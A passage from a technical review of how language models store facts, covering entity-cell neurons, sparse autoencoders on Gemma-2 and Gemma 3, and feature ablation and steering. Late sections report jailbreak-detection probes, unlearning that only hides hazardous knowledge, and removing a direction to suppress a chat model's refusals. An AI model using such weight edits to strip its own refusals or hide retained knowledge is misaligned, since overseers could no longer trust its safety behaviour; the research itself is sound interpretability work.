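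They describe this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, which slightly overstates the result. A factor of 0 switches a neuron off, whereas a factor of −3 reverses its usual contribution and triples it. This could push the model away from Obama even if the model could recognise him without the neuron.

In the reverse test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. Then they changed the activation of one neuron at that position. They scored the 109 questions that the model had answered correctly when given the real name, and counted a question as correct if the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely tokens.

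| Intervention at X | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Neuron of a different entity | 1.8% |
| Neuron of the right entity | 63.3% |

Of the 79 entities behind these questions, 41 passed with one neuron, and allowing up to five neurons raised this only to 42. Changing one neuron's activation at one position can therefore often turn a generic entity into a specific one that the model can answer questions about.

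The success rate is probably higher than it would be under normal conditions, because Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each entity and kept the best. At a strength of 1, the neuron has the value it would have if the name were present. The highest strength, 200, moves it 200 times as far from the average. The wrong neurons failed, which suggests that strong activation alone does not produce right answers, but the experiment does not show how much the neuron contributes at its usual strength.

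It is also uncertain whether these neurons represent entities or words. Misspellings of "Barack Obama", the abbreviation and full name of the FBI, and "Paris" in several scripts mostly led to the same neuron as the standard form, which is evidence that the neurons represent entities. But the list of all 200 entities includes pairs that share a neuron: Troy and Helen of Troy, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search uses only the last token.

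The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family.

| Model | Entities that passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also damaged recall for the control entity. Ordinary instruction tuning barely changed the neurons. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities.

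Where an entity cell works as described, one neuron makes Obama's spouse, birthplace and party available. The neuron does not store these facts, and Yona and colleagues think it gives access to circuits elsewhere that do. This fits one possible reading of causal tracing, in which early MLP layers identify the subject and later components supply the attribute. The entity cell findings need not conflict with the results on athletes. A model may devote a neuron to a name that appears constantly in its training data and spread less common names over many neurons, but Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities.

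### New arguments for neurons in 2026

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, opened the debate in October with an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation) have one main job. The estimate depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure. It also describes only how easy neurons are to interpret. A neuron that responds only to ships may be easy to interpret and still contribute only a fraction of what the model knows about the Titanic.

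In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see how a model's answers to factual questions changed. They also used the J-lens to read the vector each neuron writes, rather than looking only at what makes it fire. They found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

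One of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. The connection is visible only in what the neuron writes, and the sign must be reversed to see it because the neuron is gated and its relevant activations are negative.

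The example also shows that a neuron can be easy to interpret and important without storing a fact. The "John" neuron does not link John to the software or the Gospel. It raises the score of a word needed for both answers, and something earlier in the model has to activate it in the right contexts. Such neurons would pass the tests that Dai and colleagues used, because switching them off lowers the probability of the right answer.

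Shone and Dunlap describe recall as using several paths. This would explain why switching off a few neurons seldom stops the model from recalling a fact, and it agrees with evidence from attention heads and layers that recall is additive and redundant. Their account is also more optimistic than the conclusion of the *Fact Finding* posts. If most of the participating neurons have a recognisable meaning, researchers may be able to understand a distributed fact by interpreting those neurons. But "related to the fact" is a loose standard. A neuron for religious texts is related to the authorship of a Gospel, yet a hundred such neurons might still not explain how the model arrives at John instead of Luke.

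A model that stops giving an answer may still store the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Switching off neurons can likewise block access to a fact while leaving the weights that store it intact.

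In Goodfire's technical study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined how many neurons matter at any one moment in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each run they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero, which raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

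These tests used general text, where the average loss can rise only slightly even when factual recall is badly damaged. For example, if a model has a loss of 2.0 per token, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 per token. If one token in a hundred completes a factual association and the whole rise fell on those tokens, their loss would rise by 5.8 each, and each right answer would be about 330 times less likely. The published figure does not rule out damage this concentrated, though nothing suggests it occurred.

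*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Goodfire had left the expert that processes every token untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the 270M model to 21.5% in the 27B model, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Most of these neurons presumably handle grammar, topic and style, so the count for a single fact could be far smaller, but nothing in these results suggests that a prediction in a Gemma model depends on a handful of neurons.

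### Little evidence for Gemma-2

No major neuron-level study of facts has used Gemma-2. The closest appears to be *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a blog post about a roughly 20-hour exploratory project for an application to a research mentoring programme. The author intervened on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2 2B to find those with a large effect on the output, then compared their activations across prompts. Some of these neurons seemed to have stable roles, such as tracking an entity or controlling where the answer appears. The author leaves open whether the result holds beyond the few settings tested, and did not try to find the neurons that store a particular fact.

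Results from other model families are a poor guide to Gemma-2. Entity cells were clear in Qwen2.5-7B but weak in Llama-3.1-8B, although both models use gated MLP layers and are similar in size, so we cannot predict from the architecture what a search in Gemma-2 would find. The Gemma 3 figures give at most a rough idea of scale. If the share of neurons that Gemma-2 2B needs for each token fell within the Gemma 3 range, it would use about 52,000 to 91,000 of its 239,616 neurons.

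Anyone repeating these experiments on Gemma-2 will also have to account for its second normalisation, which rescales the MLP output. Setting a neuron to zero rescales the contributions of all the others in its layer, and injecting a very large activation, as Yona and colleagues did for some entities, would shrink them. If one neuron dominates the raw output, increasing its activation further changes almost nothing, because the normalised output already points almost entirely in that neuron's direction. An injection strength of 200 could therefore erase the layer's other contributions at that position, and a correct answer would be weak evidence of how the layer works when the name is actually in the prompt.

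## How sparse autoencoders are trained on Gemma-2, and what they miss

Single neurons are an awkward unit for studying facts, so many researchers use the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead, hoping that each feature matches one recognisable property. They train the SAE on activations recorded from an already trained language model, so its features depend on choices made in training the SAE as well as on the model.

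### Encoder, threshold and decoder

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder turns this list into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. For Gemma-2, Lieberum and colleagues used

$$f = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. JumpReLU leaves the encoder's output for feature $i$ unchanged if it is above a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and otherwise sets it to zero.

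Suppose the activation at "Tower" is $(3, 4, 0.5)$, where the coordinates stand for "Paris", "iron" and "bridge". The dictionary has one feature for each coordinate, all biases are zero, and every threshold is 1. The encoder produces 3, 4 and 0.5. Since 0.5 is below the threshold, $f = (3, 4, 0)$, and the reconstruction is also $(3, 4, 0)$, without the "bridge" component.

That loss is often desirable. A real dictionary has far more features than the activation has coordinates. For Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, it has at least 16,384 features for 2,304 coordinates. The features' directions must therefore overlap, so a feature can receive a small positive number when its property is absent. Earlier SAEs used an ordinary ReLU, which removes only negative numbers. To remove the 0.5, training would have to lower the bias for "bridge" by 0.5, and a real bridge with a strength of 4 would then register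 as 3.5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) showed that a separate threshold avoids this problem. On Gemma-2 9B, the paper's SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as two competing designs with the same number of active features.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

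where $\lVert f \rVert_0$, usually called L0, is the number of active features. In the example, the squared error is 0.25 and two features are active, so the loss is $0.25 + 2\lambda$. Lowering the third threshold to 0.4 would remove the error but activate another feature, for a loss of $3\lambda$. Keeping "bridge" is therefore worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below 0.25. A small $\lambda$ gives an accurate reconstruction with many active features, and a large one gives a short list that omits more.

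Older SAEs penalised the sum of the feature strengths instead of the number of active features. This shrinks the strength of every active feature. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit, the best value for "Paris" in the example would be 2.8 instead of the true value, 3. Penalising the count avoids this but makes the thresholds hard to train. For a single activation, a tiny change in a threshold usually changes neither the error nor the count, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many activations does change, because some encoder outputs lie just above or below the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from the outputs in a narrow window around the threshold. Training lowers the threshold if activating the feature in these cases reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$ on average, and raises it otherwise.

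### The Gemma Scope collection

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, most in several versions that differ in sparsity. Together they have over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. The table uses rounded dictionary sizes and numbers the layers from zero.

| Model | All layers, three sites each | Additional residual stream SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 features | Up to 524,000 at layer 12; 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
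| Gemma-2 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 features | Up to 524,000 at layer 20; 1 million at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma-2 27B | None | 131,000 at layers 10, 22 and 34 |

Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text similar to the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. They also trained a few SAEs on the instruction-tuned 9B model. On the 2B model, they trained one set of transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The training text was mostly English, which may be why the SAEs performed worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Results about facts in English prompts may therefore not carry over to other languages.

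### Where the three kinds of SAE read

Let $x$ be the residual stream entering a layer and $z$ the joined outputs of its attention heads, before the matrix $W_O$ maps them back to the stream. With Gemma-2's second normalisation, the layer computes

$$x' = x + \text{Norm}(W_O z) \qquad m = \text{Norm}_2\big(\text{MLP}(\text{Norm}_1(x'))\big) \qquad x'' = x' + m$$

The attention SAE is trained on $z$, before $W_O$ and the normalisation. The MLP SAE is trained on $m$, after the normalisation, and the residual SAE on $x''$, after the layer has added both outputs. An active MLP feature therefore represents an addition to the residual stream equal to its strength times its direction. To find what an attention feature adds, one must multiply its direction by $W_O$ and then apply a normalisation that depends on the rest of $z$.

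Where an autoencoder is trained determines what its features can show about a fact. If a "Paris" feature is active in the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 12, the information could have come from any attention or MLP layer up to that point. A "Paris" feature active in layer 12's MLP output is more specific, because that MLP added the direction at "Tower". As with a probe, though, the MLP may only have converted information already in the stream.

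Replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction consistently raised Gemma-2's prediction loss more than replacing an MLP or attention output, although the SAEs left a similar share of the variance unexplained at all three sites. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because one layer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it raises the loss only slightly. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that an MLP SAE has captured what the layer does.

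### Does a feature persist from layer to layer?

Gemma Scope has a separate dictionary for each layer, so feature 500 at layer 9 has no built-in connection to feature 500 at layer 10. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the residual streams of all layers, with each layer's vector as a separate training example. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers, because every layer adds to the same stream.

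For each feature and token, they turned the activations $h_\ell$ at the different layers into a distribution,

$$p(\ell) = \frac{h_\ell}{\sum_k h_k}$$

and measured its variance. A feature that is equally active at layers 5 and 7 has a variance of 1, and one that is active at a single layer has a variance of 0. If a feature is active only at layer 5 for one token and only at layer 15 for another, the variance is 0 for each token but 25 for the two together, assuming equal strengths.

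The results, mostly from Pythia models, resembled this last case. The variance for a single token was about 1% to 10% of a feature's variance over all tokens. Most features could be active at a wide range of layers, but for any one token they tended to be active at a single layer. A researcher therefore can't assume that a "Paris" feature will stay active from the layer where information about the city enters the residual stream to the layer where attention heads use it.

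The model doesn't necessarily erase the property after one layer. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features of each vector, so it can drop a constant contribution when others grow. The model may also change the direction in which it represents the property. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for such changes by translating each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's, but found a similar overall result for the Pythia models they tested.

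The evidence for Gemma-2 is weaker. The multi-layer SAE for the 2B model showed a similar pattern, but it left 21% of the variance unexplained, and inserting its reconstructions raised the loss by 1.483 on average. That makes the correct next token about 4.4 times less likely in a typical case. The increase in loss was the largest among the eight models tested, even though Lawson and colleagues had trained the Gemma SAE for longer than the others.

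### What the reconstruction leaves out

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists measurements for a typical Gemma Scope SAE, which reads the residual stream at layer 12 and has 16,384 features. About 80 of them are active on an average token, and the reconstruction explains 75% of the variance. Calculated from the listed lengths and angle, the difference between the original vector and its reconstruction is about 40% as long as the original.

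Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05, which makes the correct next token about 10% less likely on a typical prediction. Neuronpedia scores this at 0.99 because removing the activation raises the loss to 12.44, and the reconstruction closes 99% of that gap. But 12.44 is almost exactly the loss from guessing at random among 256,000 tokens, so a high score is easy to achieve. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a stricter comparison for GPT-4, in which inserting an SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. As with switching off weak neurons, a small average rise could also hide much larger rises on the few tokens that complete a fact.

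A larger dictionary helps only up to a point. For layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs with about 60 active features per token and fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the number of features. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 features, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for a million. It levels off at 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation beyond the largest SAE.

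Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear map could predict an SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation. The map predicted about half of the error vector, and the remaining, nonlinear part stayed at about 12% of the activation's variance as the dictionaries grew. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features than those trained on the linear part, so it seems to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary would find. It still affects the model's performance, since both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so repeating an experiment with a wider dictionary is only a limited check.

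These averages may not hold for short factual prompts. Engels and colleagues used only tokens after the first 200 in each text, because earlier ones are easier to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues found that in Gemma-2 9B, error grew with token position for residual and attention SAEs but peaked around the tenth token for MLP SAEs. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is about that long, so an MLP SAE's error may be near its peak at "of".

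When researchers remove an SAE feature, they can add the reconstruction error back unchanged so that the SAE's general inaccuracy doesn't affect the result. But if the feature represents Paris, for example, any information about Paris in the error remains in the run, and the feature will seem less important than the information it represents.

### Features that split, combine or fall silent

A wider dictionary also changes the features themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A feature supplied information the smaller SAE lacked if it improved the reconstruction, and duplicated existing information if it made the reconstruction worse. They found both kinds in GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, and also compared two Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2B model, with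 16,384 and 32,768 features.

Some of the duplicates were narrower versions of an existing feature, a pattern known as feature splitting. Others combined several features, which the training loss encourages. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" and "iron" together reconstruct $(3, 4, 0)$ with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A larger dictionary could add an "Eiffel Tower" feature with the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. At a strength of 5, this feature reconstructs the same vector alone, so the penalty falls to $\lambda$ even though the feature adds no new information.

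To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. In GPT-2 small, it split an "Einstein" feature into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The number of features involved in a fact can therefore depend on the SAE used to count them. One SAE might represent the tower and its city as two features, while another SAE trained on the same model represents them as one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

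A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already includes its information. For instance, a feature for words beginning with L might activate on most such words but not on "lion", because the "lion" feature also encodes the first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this with first letters in Gemma Scope SAEs and found more absorption in wider or sparser ones. The same could happen with facts. If an "Eiffel Tower" feature includes the direction for Paris, the general "Paris" feature may be inactive at "Tower" even though the model has already retrieved the city.

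### Google DeepMind's negative results

These flaws would not matter much if SAEs were clearly useful in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had built Gemma Scope, tested this by trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. They trained classifiers on some datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. They expected a classifier using only a few SAE features to do better on the new data than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

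The linear probe generalised better than the classifiers built on SAE features. It ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly on the new data, scoring 0.999 out of 1. Classifiers based on a single feature could not fit the training set. Those with about 20 features could, but did clearly worse on the new data. There, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activation, while the gap on familiar data was only 0.0018. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that the original activation contained.

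Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs at several tasks, including finding accidental patterns in datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that better reconstruction may not improve results on the tasks researchers care about. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and made further research on them a lower priority.

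This result is a reason for caution about using SAEs to localise facts, but it doesn't show that they can't do it. Harmful intent is a vague category that may have no single feature, whereas "Paris" is more specific. An SAE can also be useful here without beating a probe, because a probe can find only the attribute it was trained to find, while researchers can use an SAE to find features they hadn't thought to look for. For example, an SAE feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to discover that only the harmless part of their training data contained questions, and they corrected the data before comparing the methods. The lost information is a more direct concern, because it shows that something can be easy to read in Gemma-2's activations and still be partly missing from the SAE's representation of them.

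### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a successor to Gemma Scope for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs with 16,000 or 256,000 features for the same three sites in every layer, and residual stream SAEs with up to a million features at four depths. The chat models have their own SAEs, adapted using the models' responses to user prompts.

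The training loss is different too. Instead of charging the same amount for every active feature, it penalises the distance from a target number $L^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

A second penalty discourages features that are active on many tokens, because such features tend to be hard to interpret. The original loss controlled only the average number of active features, so a few could be active very often if others were rarely active. In *Jumping Ahead*, fewer than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were active on more than a tenth of tokens. But even 70 such features would account for at least seven of the features active on an average token. With a strong version of the new penalty, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate these high-frequency features.

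They also used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. This encourages general features to stay active when more specific ones are available. Smith and colleagues had reported that the method substantially reduces absorption and unwanted combinations, but McDougall and colleagues still list feature splitting as an open problem and ask whether Matryoshka training helps.

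Other additions cover connections between layers. Every layer now has transcoders, and the two smallest models also have transcoders that span all layers. Each model also has crosscoders trained on four layers together. A crosscoder feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and any later ones in the group, so a single feature can represent a property that persists across those layers. For some configurations, McDougall and colleagues also provide SAEs trained from different random starting points. Researchers can use these to check whether a feature that seems to represent a fact reappears when only the starting point changes.

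## Ablating and steering features to find facts in Gemma-2

If an SAE feature helps the model recall a fact, removing it should make the right answer less likely. In an ablation experiment, researchers set the feature's strength to zero during a run and measure the change in the output. In a steering experiment, they add a multiple of the feature's direction, usually a large multiple, to the residual stream. Both methods have produced large effects in Gemma-2. In other tests, though, SAE features did little or no better than neurons or single coordinates of the residual stream.

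### Removing the most active features

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares features with neurons in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Chen, Cao and colleagues used ParaRel, a dataset with 328 wordings for 38 relations. A typical prompt is "Heaton Park is located in", which the model should complete with "Manchester". For each prompt, they selected every feature whose strength was more than 30% of the highest strength in any layer.

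To ablate these features, they encoded the activation with the SAE, set the selected strengths to zero, decoded the result and put it in place of the original activation. They then measured the relative fall in the answer's probability:

$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

If the probability of "Manchester" falls from 0.60 to 0.09, a drop of 85%, ΔProb is 0.85. The comparison method sets individual neurons to zero, choosing them with a variant of the integrated-gradients method that Dai and colleagues used on BERT.

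| Units removed | ΔProb, 2B | ΔProb, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream features after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| MLP features | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Post-attention features | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Removing only the most active residual stream feature after the MLP lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron. SAE features also had larger effects than directions from two older statistical methods, independent component analysis and principal component analysis, which reached 0.58 and 0.45 respectively for MLP activations in the 2B model.

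The interpretability score is the correlation between a unit's actual activations and those predicted by another language model, gpt-4o-mini. The model received the three facts with the highest activations from a sample of 20, then predicted the unit's activation on six further facts, three with high activations and three chosen at random. This test favours sparse units, because a feature that is inactive on most facts is easier to predict than a neuron that is slightly active on many.

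In another experiment, Chen and colleagues selected the features and neurons associated with five relations, such as a region's official language, and measured their activations on sets of 2,591 facts. The share of facts belonging to the five relations rose from 0% to 100% across the sets. The features' average activation rose with that share. The neurons were clearly active even when the set contained none of these relations, and their average activation changed little between 60% and 100%. This is evidence that the features are more selective than the neurons, but the experiment compared relations, not individual facts. A feature that responds to any question about an official language would pass this test even if it didn't distinguish one region from another.

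### Why the largest effect says little about storage

The information in a residual stream feature can come from any earlier layer. Suppose an MLP layer early in Gemma-2 retrieves "Manchester" at the token "Park", and an attention head in layer 18 copies it to the end of the prompt. Removing a "Manchester" feature from the last token's vector after layer 20 would then stop the model from answering correctly, even though the MLP in layer 20 did not retrieve the fact. The score of 0.85 shows that the selected features carry information the model needs, but it does not show which weights supplied that information.

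The MLP features are more specific, but an MLP layer acting at the end of the prompt may only strengthen an answer that attention has already moved there. Breaking the effects down by token position would help distinguish this from enrichment at the subject, but Chen and colleagues do not do this.

The selection rule may also favour late layers. Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma-2's activations vary in length by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and their released SAEs work on activations at their original scale. With these SAEs, a single threshold for the whole model would tend to pick features from the layers with the longest activations. In the residual stream, those are generally the later layers, where the answer may already be present. An appendix to *The Knowledge Microscope* describes standardising the activations first, which would reduce this bias.

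The researchers also did not add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so ΔProb includes the effect of the reconstruction. In an invented example, "Manchester" has a probability of 0.60 with the original activation, 0.45 with the full reconstruction, and 0.15 after ablating the selected features. ΔProb is 0.75, but 0.25 of that comes from the reconstruction alone. Neuron ablation avoids this problem because researchers can set neurons to zero without rebuilding the rest of the activation. Reporting the drop relative to the full reconstruction would make the comparison fairer.

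A feature of the MLP activations is a direction across many neurons, so removing it can change far more of the activation than silencing one neuron. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and a feature with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a strength of 5. Removing the feature deletes the whole vector, while silencing the stronger neuron leaves the other neuron's activation of 3. Removing the feature would have the larger effect even if the feature had no special connection to the fact.

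### The SAEs do not match Gemma Scope

Chen and colleagues state that they used the SAEs from Gemma Scope, but their descriptions do not fit the released collection.

| | SAEs in *The Knowledge Microscope* | Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Features, 2B | 36,864 | 16,384 or 65,536 |
| Features, 9B | 57,344 | 16,384 or 131,072 |
| MLP site | Neuron activations, by the stated dimensions | MLP output after normalisation |
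| Attention site | Residual stream after attention | Joined head outputs |
| Third site | Residual stream after the MLP | Residual stream after the MLP |

The dictionary sizes in the paper are four times the number of neurons per MLP layer, which the paper calls the model's hidden dimension. An appendix gives the researchers' own training settings, including a sigmoid activation function, whereas Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. The researchers may therefore have trained their own SAEs for at least some of the experiments. If so, the published quality measurements for Gemma Scope do not apply to those SAEs, and downloading Gemma Scope is not enough to reproduce the results.

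The low score for post-attention features adds to the uncertainty. The residual stream after attention in layer 13 equals the stream after the MLP in layer 12 plus one attention output, so the two should contain almost the same information. Yet in the 2B model, removing features had about half as much effect at the post-attention site as at the post-MLP site. This gap would be less surprising if the features actually came from Gemma Scope's attention SAEs, because removing them would affect only what attention added.

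Chen and colleagues also argue that the dictionary's size hardly matters. They compared dictionaries of 9,216 features with ones two, four and eight times as large, and checked whether active features had corresponding index numbers. For instance, feature 100 in the smallest dictionary would match feature 200 or 201 in one twice as large. Between 88% and 94% of the features matched. But the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, because shuffling them does not change its output. Separately trained dictionaries should therefore not match so closely, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why they do. This makes the result weak evidence that the measured effects would be the same with another dictionary.

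### Erasing invented private details

Chen and colleagues also tested whether features could guide a permanent change to the weights. They finetuned the models on 1,500 invented phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, with six wordings for each, and then tried to erase this information.

The FeatureErase method finds the neurons whose entries in each selected feature's direction exceed 0.1 in absolute value, then sets some of those neurons' output weights to zero. The neuron-based alternative sets all the output weights of each selected neuron to zero.

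| | FeatureErase | Neuron method |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about erased details that the model fails | about 0.8 | about 0.65 |
| Reworded questions that it fails | about 0.7 | about 0.25 |
| Unrelated questions that it still answers correctly | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. FeatureErase did better than the neuron method on every measure in the table, but the neuron method was a weak baseline. After its edits, the models failed about 80% of the unrelated questions but only about 65% of those about the details they were supposed to forget, so it seems to have damaged recall in general. FeatureErase was more selective, although the models it edited still failed about 30% of the unrelated questions.

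It is also unclear which weights FeatureErase changes. The paper's formula uses a feature's number as the row of the weight matrix to edit, but in the 2B model the dictionary has 36,864 features and the matrix has only 2,304 rows. The experiment supposedly used residual stream features, but the paper's limitations section restricts the method to SAEs trained on MLP layers. Whichever weights it changes, a selective edit shows only that changing them can disrupt recall, not that they stored the details.

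### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Some features affect factual recall without containing any particular fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* looked for features in Gemma-2 that distinguish names the model knows from names it doesn't. The dataset contained about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers asked the base models for several attributes of each, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a few lucky guesses could put an unfamiliar entity in the wrong group.

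They then recorded which residual stream features were active at the last token of each name, and scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f^{\text{known}}$ and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 70% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.65. The score for unknown entities has the opposite sign. To find general features, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

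In Gemma-2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The middle layers also scored best in the 9B model. The chosen features generalised across entity types. In the 2B model, one feature responded to both "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The feature for unknown entities was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

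To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma-2, which sometimes refuses to answer questions about entities it doesn't know. They changed the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction. Steering with the feature for unknown entities made the 2B model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities for each type, far more than it normally did. It could also produce a refusal to give LeBron James's birthplace. Steering with the feature for known entities reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the unmodified model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player, but the steered model gave August 1, 1994. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

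These results need some caution because the intervention was strong. $\alpha$ ranged from 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector at those layers. If the added vector is at right angles to the original, normalisation leaves the original with only about 45% of its usual length. Steering with random features controlled for such damage, but the result can still depend on the exact strength. In an example about a player called Leo Barnhorst, the output was a refusal at strengths of 200, 300 and 400, but at 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player.

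A test without large additions supports the steering results. The researchers changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the direction for unknown entities. For an output matrix $W$ and a direction $d$ of length 1, the new matrix is

$$W' = W - W d\,d^{\top}$$

This greatly reduced refusals, so the chat model seems to use the direction when it refuses. The SAEs were trained on the base model, which suggests that finetuning used a distinction the base model already represented.

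### How familiarity affects recall

The known-entity feature marks an entity as familiar but does not supply facts about it. It adds the same direction for LeBron James as for *12 Angry Men*, so it cannot determine whether the answer is Akron or Sidney Lumet. It is also much less specific than the entity cells in Qwen models, which respond to particular names. Steering made the model treat Wilson Brown as a familiar name but did not give it a true birth date. When steering made the model refuse to answer about LeBron James, it changed none of the weights that hold his birthplace.

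*Do I Know This Entity?* suggests one way familiarity could control access to facts. In the two extraction heads identified in the 2B model, attention from the last token to the entity was stronger for known names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature weakened this attention, even for known names, while steering with the known-entity feature strengthened it. These opposite effects are hard to explain as general disruption. When a name is represented as unknown, the model may therefore attend to it less and be less likely to extract an attribute, whether or not the name's vector contains one.

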